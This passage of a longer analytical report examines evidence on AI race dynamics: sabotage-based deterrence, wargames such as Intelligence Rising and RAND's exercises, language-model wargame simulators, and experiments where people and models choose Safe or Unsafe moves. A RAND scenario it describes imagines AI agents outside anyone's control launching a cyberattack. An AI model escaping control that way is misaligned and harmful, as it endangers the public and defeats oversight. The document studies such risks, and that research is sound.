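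Since no state wants a rival to lose control of its AI, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even without a treaty. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but the argument for sharing doesn't depend on it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, a rival will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has reason to make the bid. They call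 this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the proposal assumes that a rational state would rather attack than be dominated. Katzke and Futerman see the likely attack as a reason not to start a race, and suggest that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to rely on the threat of attack itself.

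Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the comparison with nuclear weapons, which suggests that a frightening standoff can stay calm for decades. Without that comparison, several of the proposal's claims need their own evidence.

- **Timing.** Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, with weapons that survive it. In Tan's model, a state that loses the AGI race has no such second strike. The saboteur must therefore act before the rival finishes, which means being the first to attack.
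- **Visibility.** Radar can detect a missile launch. AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
- **Effect.** A nuclear reply would be devastating, but a cyberattack may only delay a project that its owner can rebuild. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that governments might still take the risk if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage, and cite the Cuban missile crisis.

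In one respect the threat is more believable than the nuclear threat it is modelled on, because a government can damage a data centre without being destroyed in return, or at least may think it can.

Without the nuclear comparison, a conditional claim remains, and it can be put in numbers. In the first row of the RAND table, a country gets 7 if it accelerates alone and 6 under mutual restraint. If successful sabotage would leave the accelerating country with 3, the payoff of the country left behind, it does better to hold back when sabotage has more than a 25 percent chance of success. That is a modest requirement, but the calculation leaves out whether the saboteur would accept the risk of retaliation, and nobody has good evidence on either point. The long absence of nuclear war doesn't provide that evidence, because it concerns a different threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is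 reassuring even about nuclear weapons, since they regard the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence as a near certainty.

The threat of sabotage and the danger of war in *The Manhattan Trap* also depend on governments taking superintelligence seriously in time. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many officials will dismiss it as science fiction until they see strong evidence. If so, a preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies, and a state that tried to build superintelligence would have less to fear from saboteurs.

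## Intelligence Rising and what a wargame can show

No official has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival close to building superintelligence, but a wargame can show what people do in that role. In Intelligence Rising, a wargame about an AI race, teams of players act as governments and AI companies.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) dates Intelligence Rising to 2018, although researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried a free-form exercise in July 2017. The game now has five versions, from an online game to a free-form exercise for AI researchers and senior decision-makers, according to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

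### How a game runs

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version of the game for eight players. Two play the president and defence minister of China, two play their American counterparts, and the others play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. More recent games have included teams for OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

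Each turn of the tabletop version has the same steps.

1. The players negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. It may take two "policy actions" of any kind, such as regulating a product, lobbying a government or spying on a rival. It also divides its AI "talent" among research projects and products, in public or in secret.
3. The facilitator, who runs the game, resolves all the moves at once and tells the players how the world has changed.

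Technology advances along a tree in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project, so more talent makes success more likely. The facilitator keeps scores for each team's budget and for its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. A "world chaos" score represents global instability, including the damage done when excitement about AI distracts governments from problems such as climate change.

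Safety outcomes in the game depend more on judgement, because Avin and colleagues give no formula linking the players' safety work to the chance of an accident. In the free-form games, the facilitator decides what follows from the players' actions, sometimes using random numbers. One game played in Cambridge ended in a fictional 2035 with reports that someone had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

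Free-form games last four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Afterwards, the facilitator reveals whatever was still hidden, and the players judge how well they met their roles' goals. They also record any rulings they disagreed with.

### What the facilitators reported

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that ran between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements asked the three senior facilitators structured questions about what they had learned.

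The facilitators described races that destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change a game's course dramatically. The facilitators saw that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their governments, and concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

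Avin and colleagues had seen related patterns in a small number of earlier games. In almost all of them, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Players often had to cooperate on safety for all of them to do well. Cooperation was easier when it began early or when players shared a threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a recent major accident. The finding about accidents differs from Tan's view that a limited accident would not slow a race between states, although accidents in a game do not harm the players.

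The early games also bear on the premise that decision-makers respond to payoffs. As the number of possible projects grew, some players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues think this was partly a product of the rules, but that real decision-makers could be overloaded by options in the same way.

These patterns are limited evidence because they come from three people's reflections on 43 games, some played almost four years before Gruetzemacher and colleagues submitted their paper. One question was which insights about AI's next ten years policymakers need to hear. A facilitator could answer it sincerely without separating what happened in the games from what they already believed. Another question, about how the facilitators' own views had changed, was a better test of whether the games taught them anything.

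### Where the race in the game comes from

The designers deliberately built a race into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as dealing with conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. The designers made talent scarce partly to create tension between the teams. Avin and colleagues cite a forecasting researcher who lists conflict between decision-makers among the conditions for a useful role-play. Racing in such a game is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would race without those rules.

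The length of a turn also matters. Teams choose their moves simultaneously, so a team that secretly breaks an agreement has at least until the end of the turn before anyone can respond, and a turn can represent two years. Slow detection can undermine restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, so an agreement that fails in the game might last outside it if rivals notice cheating within weeks.

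Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they sped up technological progress in the game, partly to make it more dramatic, and they tell players about this bias in every debrief. Fast progress leaves less time for safety research and makes a lead more valuable, so the game's design favours the race argument before players make any decisions.

Players bring their own assumptions. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants, but far fewer knew what the head of an AI lab does. Someone who has only an afternoon to work out a role will probably draw on business rivalries they have read about, or on the Cold War if they are playing a president. Assigning a role also changes how people read evidence. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role.

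The facilitator's beliefs affect the game through the rulings. If a facilitator thinks sabotage rarely works, players will learn not to try it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox helped develop the game and are among those who report its lessons. This isn't improper, but a designer who already thought races were dangerous would be likely to notice games that ended badly because of one. An outside observer with a written record of every game could check whether this had skewed the reported lessons.

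### RAND's exercises and AI 2027

RAND runs a series of shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Predd, Chessen and Smith ran one of them six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025). Players advise the American president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants government support.

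The players' advice depended on their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. The players disagreed about the value of being first and the size of the danger, and in the formal models these quantities determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

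The exercise can't show whether China would race, because the scenario assumes it will. The scenario also uses the word "moonshot", which evokes the 1960s space race. Running the exercise again with the same facts and a more neutral word, such as "programme", would show whether the word affects the advice.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes its method more fully. Ten to 16 people act as a single committee for two hours while dedicated notetakers record the discussion.

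| | Intelligence Rising | Two Moonshots |
|---|---|---|
| Games behind the findings | 43 | 6 |
| Length of a game | 4 to 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Who plays | Usually two governments and two companies | One American committee |
| Who decides what rivals do | Other players | The scenario |
| Record | Facilitators' reflections afterwards | Notes taken during play |

Intelligence Rising can therefore show how rivals react to each other, while RAND has a better record of why people chose as they did.

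The AI Futures Project, whose invented figures Gan used in the calibrated race model, also runs wargames. Roughly 25 tabletop exercises went into writing *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, according to a teaching guide on a private blog. If later games start from that scenario and end in a similar race, they do not independently confirm it, because earlier games helped shape it. The group has also tried a version in which an unusually cautious and competent American government leads an international pause. Comparing the two versions would reveal more about what causes a race than playing either one many times.

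### What the games are evidence for

A single wargame can reveal a possibility that nobody had listed. In Smith and colleagues' scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the players learn only later that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Players who blamed China wanted responses incompatible with those favored by players who blamed a rogue AI. This suggests a link between two dangers that Rendall and colleagues treat separately, since a government could mistake another country's loss of control over its AI for an attack and start a war.

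Researchers should list the possibilities they know of before play begins, so they can tell which ideas from the game are new. Many topics from the early free-form games, such as espionage and secret research, would probably have been on such a list. But some players went around the rules and founded new organisations or proposed products that the designers had not included.

A wargame can also test whether players can carry out the steps of an argument. *The Manhattan Trap* claims that a state facing defeat in the race would have reason to attack its rival's project. In a game, the China player would have to discover the project, find a way to damage it, and prefer the risk of retaliation to the risk of domination. If capable players repeatedly got stuck at one step, that part of the argument would need repair. If they completed every step, the steps would at least be consistent with one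 another under that facilitator's rulings.

Wargames are most useful as evidence against claims that something must happen. The argument that neither side will slow down implies that rivals won't reach an agreement, but players of Intelligence Rising often did, even though the rules encouraged rivalry. Those agreements are more informative than the races in the game. They are still limited evidence, because the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and people who play for that reason may be unusually willing to cooperate. Many of the agreements also came under strain, so they don't show that a real one would last.

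These games do not support an estimate of how likely a race is in the real world. If all 43 games had contained a race, we could be 95 percent confident that a race would occur in more than 93 percent of further games with the same rules and similar players. But that would not establish whether the real world has those rules.

Avin and colleagues offer a reason to take role-play seriously as a forecasting method. They cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts or novices who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. This finding is about role-play in general, so it doesn't depend on any one precedent. But the researchers could check those forecasts against decisions the real parties had made, which nobody can yet do for a forecast of how governments would behave on the verge of superintelligence. Role-players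 may also do worse when the technology is unfamiliar.

The people who run the games mostly claim less than this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, though also useful for exploring plausible futures. After 52 runs of nine scenarios, Girven wrote for the RAND team that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its page on "Day After" AGI games, but running more games does not make them more realistic.

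More games would help answer the narrower question of whether changing one condition changes what players do. Suppose that players race in 70 percent of ordinary games and in 40 percent of games with reliable inspections. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 42 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is almost 400 hours of Intelligence Rising, or twice what the facilitators ran in four years. RAND's two-hour format would take about 170 hours. Even then, the result would be about players, and it would be less clean than the result of a controlled experiment with fixed payoffs.

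### Language models as players

Language models can play the same game many times quickly. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which models act as the players and the umpire. Each player model receives the story so far and a description of its character, then proposes an action. The umpire model combines the proposals into an account of what happens next, and is told to include unexpected consequences. A tabletop exercise that takes people twenty minutes or more takes the program less than one minute.

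In one test, Hogan and Brennen had the leaders of two fictional countries dispute a province. They told some leaders to avoid war at all costs ("doves") and others to pursue their national aims even if that meant starting a war ("hawks"). They ran each combination 20 times, and each run had a single move that covered one year.

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
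| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one conflict and four could easily be luck. If the two settings were equally dangerous, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. The jump from four to 14 is much harder to explain by chance. However, the hawks' instructions allowed them to start a war, so the result mainly shows that the models followed their instructions. Hogan and Brennen caution against relying on the raw probabilities.

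The same problem would affect a simulated AI race played by language models. If their instructions told them to reach AGI first, they would probably race. Without such an instruction, they would have to rely on their training text. Hogan and Brennen's models had no training for the game and saw no examples of play, so their portrayal of rival leaders came from general training text. For most language models, that text includes a great deal about the Cold War, as well as novels about machines that escape human control. A race between a simulated Washington and a simulated Beijing could therefore just reproduce accounts of the nuclear arms race.

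People have read different parts of the same history and disagree about what it means, while a thousand runs of one language model would mostly repeat that model's interpretation. If the umpire is also a language model, the same interpretation would also influence which plans succeed.

A researcher could check this by removing the familiar labels. The models would get the same payoffs, risks and information twice, first as a race between the United States and China and then as a choice between two unnamed organisations, without words such as "race" or "superpower". If they raced less often in the second version, the labels must have caused some of the racing. If they raced just as often, the history could still be influencing them, since a model might recognise a security dilemma without its usual names.

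Models may be more useful alongside human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how they can assist players, act as allies or adversaries, and invent new events in response to the players' decisions. Hogan and Brennen point out that a model's tendency to make things up, a fault in most uses, makes open-ended games possible. An invented event can help players find a possibility they had missed, because they can judge for themselves whether it is plausible, but it doesn't help estimate how often an AI race would end in disaster.

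## Laboratory experiments on racing, with people and with language models

Laboratory experiments fix the payoffs that a wargame leaves to a facilitator's judgement, so researchers can change one condition and compare what players do. The experiment closest to an AI race takes its payoffs from a mathematical model, which explains some of its results.

### An evolutionary model of the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) describe two developers who compete in rounds. In each round they divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A developer that plays Safe pays a cost *c* for precautions and moves at speed 1. One that plays Unsafe skips the precautions and moves *s* times as fast. The first to finish the race also wins a prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*,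 and one that does so half the time loses everything with probability *p*/2. This loss harms nobody else.

Each of 100 simulated developers follows one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or Safe at first and then whatever the rival did last. The developers compare earnings and tend to adopt strategies that earn more, so successful strategies spread without any developer calculating an equilibrium. This approach is called evolutionary game theory.

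If the prize is large and close, the round payoffs hardly matter. The table gives each developer's expected share of the prize per round, scaled so that two Safe developers get 0.5 each. Unsafe developers finish in fewer rounds, which multiplies their share per round by *s*.

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | *s*(1 − *p*) | 0.5*s*(1 − *p*) |

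Two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But Unsafe play tends to spread until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), above which Safe earns more in an evenly split population. With *s* = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. Below this range both developers gain by hurrying, and above it they are careful without any rules.

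The dilemma zone is wide mostly because the model is winner-take-all, so even a slightly faster developer takes the whole prize. If Unsafe play were only 1 percent faster, the zone would still run from 1 to 67 percent. Copying an Unsafe rival doesn't help, because the copier falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

When the prize is far away, the model can produce the opposite problem, in which developers choose Safe even though both would expect to earn more if both chose Unsafe. Suppose only the round payoffs matter, with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 20 percent, and a regulator catches half of all Unsafe moves, which then earn nothing. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two Unsafe ones expect 1.2 each. But Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it earns 1 instead of 0.96 against a Safe rival and 1.8 instead of 1.2 against an Unsafe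 one. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But their measure of social welfare averages the developers' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to the public.

Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get. They derive the zones without drawing on any past race, and they don't estimate *s* or *p* for real companies.

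### The experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this model into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, which 27 people failed five times.

The software matched participants in pairs. Each participant represented a company in a "technological race", and the instructions promised "technological supremacy" to whoever made the most progress. The rules they read didn't mention AI.

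- In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it had a 20 percent chance of ending, which gives nine rounds on average.
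- The player with the most steps won 100 units, or each got 50 in a tie.
- The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Each pair faced one of the three maximum risks. A hundred units were worth £2, and each participant also received a fixed £2.

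### What the prize does to the game

Two players who always choose Safe each expect 59 units, 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. If one of them plays Unsafe once in a nine-round race, that player earns 8 from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and the whole prize of 100, for a total of 110.4, while the rival gets 8.6. One Unsafe move in nine carries a setback risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

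The table shows what a player can expect from different numbers of Unsafe moves in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Unsafe moves | Earnings before any setback | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 110.4 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 111.8 | 109.3 | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| 9 | 121.6 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

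Almost all the gain comes from the first Unsafe move, because half a step is enough to win the whole prize. Without the prize, a player could earn at most 21.6 over nine rounds, about a fifth of the prize.

Suppose the players instead divided the 100 units in proportion to their steps, and each faced their own setback risk. One Unsafe move against a Safe rival would then be worth 57.6 at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 55.6 at 90 percent, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Safe would also be the better choice against a rival who always chose Unsafe. The incentive to race would therefore disappear at the two higher risks, though at 10 percent an Unsafe move would still be slightly better. The experiment can show how people behave in a winner-take-all contest, but it isn't evidence that AI development is one.

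Players can still be tempted to play Unsafe against a rival who copies each move. Suppose both players are Safe until the fifth round, when one plays Unsafe once, and the rival copies that move in the sixth. There is a 20 percent chance that the race ends before the rival can respond, and otherwise the two tie. At the highest risk, the Unsafe move raises the first player's expected earnings from 59 to about 61. Domingos and Han find that starting Safe and then copying is the only stable strategy at that risk, but they compare only four strategies, none of which lets a player wait until the fifth round to play Unsafe.

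The game also omits the premise that accidents hurt other people. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who trails by half a step faces no risk, however many Unsafe moves they make. Domingos and Han note that limiting the risk to the player is a limitation, since real safety failures often harm others.

### The hypotheses that failed

Domingos and Han preregistered the study in May 2024, publishing their hypotheses before they collected data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis.

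From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. I calculate from the published figures that a true difference of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely, though allowing for the pairing of participants would widen that margin somewhat.

This null result matters for race arguments, which assume that decision-makers respond to payoffs. If both players always choose Unsafe, each has an expected payoff of 27.2 at the lower of these risks and 6.8 at the higher. Participants saw their accumulated risk on screen in every round, yet they chose Unsafe at almost the same rate at both levels. Volunteers who respond so weakly to a known danger do not fit models in which firms weigh small changes in hazard against profit well.

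After seeing these results, Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two treatments. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table of averages clearly supports the version given here.) However, they collected these data later, and 69 percent of the participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant.

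### What people seemed to respond to

Domingos and Han then used a logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a person plays Unsafe. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. In the simpler version of the analysis, its coefficient is 0.863, which means that an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds by about 2.4 compared with a Safe one. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 percent. In the fullest version, the coefficient is 0.607 for a person whose own last move was Safe, which would raise the same 50 percent to about 65 percent.

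The evidence that people take more risk when they are behind is much weaker, despite the paper's title. The fullest analysis lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up its coefficients gives the following.

| Moves in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log odds of Unsafe play |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.3 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.1 |
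| Only the participant Unsafe | +0.2 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.2 |

A negative number means that people who were ahead took less risk, as the title implies. This effect is clear only after both players had chosen Safe, and even then it is barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It is not significant without a variable for the participant's first move (*p* = 0.113). In the simplest analysis that includes position, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often.

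Falling behind could still have an effect despite this pattern. Each Unsafe move puts a player half a step further ahead, so people who like Unsafe play tend to be in front, which could hide the effect.

Results of this kind deserve less weight than preregistered ones because researchers who search a dataset can test many patterns, and on average one in 20 random patterns will pass the usual test. Testing many patterns can't by itself explain the copying result, whose coefficient in the simpler analysis is seven times its standard error. The coefficient for falling behind is only twice its standard error. If Domingos and Han had tried one other measure of position, a standard correction would double the *p* value to about 0.1.

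Even the copying result is less certain than it looks. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own overall tendency towards Unsafe play. That analysis may understate copying, because two people who copy each other will look like a pair with a shared taste for risk. Each move also depends on everything before it, so Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as causal. I think copying is probably real, but I would treat the effect of falling behind as a hypothesis for another experiment.

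*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also fits an evolutionary model to the data, adding a fourth strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies. The reference version, in which players strongly favour strategies that earn more, predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. In the best-fitting version, players respond very weakly to earnings. When they compare their own strategy with one that earns 50 units more, they switch to it 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This version comes closer to the human averages, but mainly because its players hardly respond to the incentives that were supposed to explain their behaviour.

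Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment can't test that recommendation because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed.

### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues, who include Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Each of the seven commercial models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, played 30 races against a copy of itself. They also reanalysed the human data and obtained almost the same coefficients, such as 0.606 instead of 0.607 for the rival's last move. This confirms the original arithmetic but is not a second experiment on people.

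A model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check its understanding before interpreting its behaviour. They gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score the end of a race | 53% |
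| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could state the rules but often failed to apply them, so testing it only on the rules would have overstated its understanding of the game. Its accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent when the researchers supplied a verified calculation.

Pham and colleagues did not give this test to the seven commercial models whose play they compare with people's. Larger models may well do better at the arithmetic, but without the test it is unclear whether a model that plays Safe takes the risk into account or is merely responding to the word "safe".

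Wording also changed what the Qwen model did. When the prompt explained how each move would affect its payoff, progress and risk, its Unsafe rate was 61 percent instead of 52, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight stories. Six of the stories led to different play from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, even though the game was the same. The largest gap in a full race was 34 percentage points.

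This is close to the test without familiar labels that simulated wargames need. But in the letter version, the model correctly answered only 12.5 percent of questions about updating the state, so it may have been confused instead of reacting to the stories. The researchers also didn't fully separate the choice of letters from the order of the runs.

The commercial models differed widely from one another. This table gives the percentage of Unsafe moves at each maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The human figures leave out the first round.

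| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The three Gemini models played Unsafe less as the risk rose, which people did not do between 60 and 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That pattern gives two copies of the model their best joint result, since at a maximum risk of 10 percent two Unsafe players expect 61.2 each, slightly more than the 59 from staying Safe.

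A language model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still behave differently. In the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano was Unsafe 54 percent of the time and people 56 percent, but the rival's last move helped predict what people did and was of little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied far more than any model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly Safe patterns.

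A short instruction about personality affected the models' play more than the risk in the game did. The researchers told each model how willing its company's executive was to take risks. Unsafe play was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to play. A simulated race between companies can therefore turn out safe or reckless according to how its designer describes the executives.

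Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of a model. Han and colleagues' theory implies that the dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate went from 16 percent with three players to 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Each condition had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results neither support nor refute the theory.

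### From volunteers to company boards

An experiment does not depend on comparing AI to the Cold War, but using it to predict what companies will do requires a different comparison. The volunteers copied their rivals, and a reader has to judge whether an AI company's board is similar enough to them to do the same. Gilboa and colleagues describe this judgement of similarity for economic models.

Every volunteer saw exactly whether the rival had been Safe or Unsafe. A board sees a rival's products and release dates but little of its testing, so it may copy the rival's speed without knowing whether the rival gave up any safety. The volunteers also chose alone, with at most two minutes for each decision and a prize worth £2. A board deliberates as a group, with legal advice and far more at stake. It isn't clear whether this makes boards more careful or better at finding reasons to keep up with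 a rival.

People may match a competitor's risk-taking in many settings, so the comparison does not depend on a single past case. Older experiments on contests help show how general this pattern is.

Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found that the winner's choice in one round of an investment tournament strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next. Participants took less risk when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had done, and also when there were fewer contestants. Because the experimenters changed the information deliberately, this is stronger evidence of copying than the regression in the AI race game.

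It also complicates Domingos and Han's recommendation that policymakers make development more transparent. News about winners can encourage risk-taking, because in a contest that rewards risk the winners will often be people who took risks and were lucky. Publishing every lab's safety record would differ from publishing only who has the best model.

In many contest experiments, a risky choice may raise or lower a person's performance, so someone who is behind has good reason to gamble. In the AI race game, an Unsafe move always gains half a step, and the danger comes later. Taking risks when behind therefore means something different in the two kinds of experiment.

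In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka found that risk-taking in a two-person contest depends on the size of the lead and on whether the players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the leader can protect the lead by making the same gamble as the follower. AI companies that rely on similar methods could be in this position, but the AI race game doesn't include that possibility.

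Being behind can also make people reduce their effort. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, which assigned participants' starting positions, average research effort was highest among tied players and lowest among followers. *Racing with uncertainty*, another patent-race experiment, found that investment mostly did not respond to the gap between competitors in the way theory predicted. Effort is not the same as risk, but a trailing company that cuts its research budget is not acting as if it were desperate to catch up.

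Risk taking also depends on a contest's sharpness, meaning how strongly performance determines who wins. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests with two and eight players. In some, a better performance only improved the odds of winning, while in others the best performer always won. People were especially prone to take risks in eight-player contests that the best performer always won. Sharpness is similar to what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, which the AI race game sets to its maximum.

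Competition may have little average effect on risk-taking. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not before a card game that measures risk-taking. Those who competed were more physiologically aroused, but overall they did not take more or less risk. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and the card game is not a race. But unlike the AI race experiment, this study includes a comparison group with no rival.

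Experiments on students can miss effects that appear among professionals. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they were ranked, even without a prize for rank. Students took more risk only when there was a tournament prize.

Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, found that announcing winners or losers publicly had only a minor effect on professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk. If the leaders of AI companies resemble these professionals, the volunteers in the AI race game may understate the effect of falling behind. But that inference relies on a comparison between finance and AI, which is a weaker form of precedent.

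### A better experiment

An experiment could test the race argument by varying the competition. Some participants would race alone against the clock, some would race a rival for a prize divided in proportion to progress, and some would race a rival for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If Unsafe play were equally common in all three groups, competition would not be causing it. Another condition should make a setback destroy the rival's earnings too, because the argument about AI includes danger to other people.

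To isolate copying, researchers could have participants play against a computer that makes Unsafe moves at random, and tell them so. The computer's moves couldn't be a response to the participants' moves, so any tendency to follow the computer would be caused by its behaviour. Randomly giving one player a half-step head start would isolate the effect of falling behind. Researchers should preregister both predictions, because the existing data suggested them.

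Such an experiment would be affordable. Judging by how much individuals varied in the published data, detecting a 10-point difference in Unsafe play would take 90 to 180 people per group, depending on how alike the two members of a pair are. A design with two kinds of prize and two kinds of setback would have four groups, so it would need at most about 720 people. Paying them at the original study's rates, which were no more than £7 each, would cost about £5,000.

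It is harder to test whether the results apply to boards. Researchers could run the same game with groups of managers who must agree on each move, and with staff from AI companies, and compare both with individual volunteers. They could also describe the game to some groups as an AI race and to others as a choice between two unnamed projects. Language models would be useful for trying out the instructions beforehand, provided that only models that have passed the comprehension test play the game.

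## How AI companies have behaved under competition, 2025–2026

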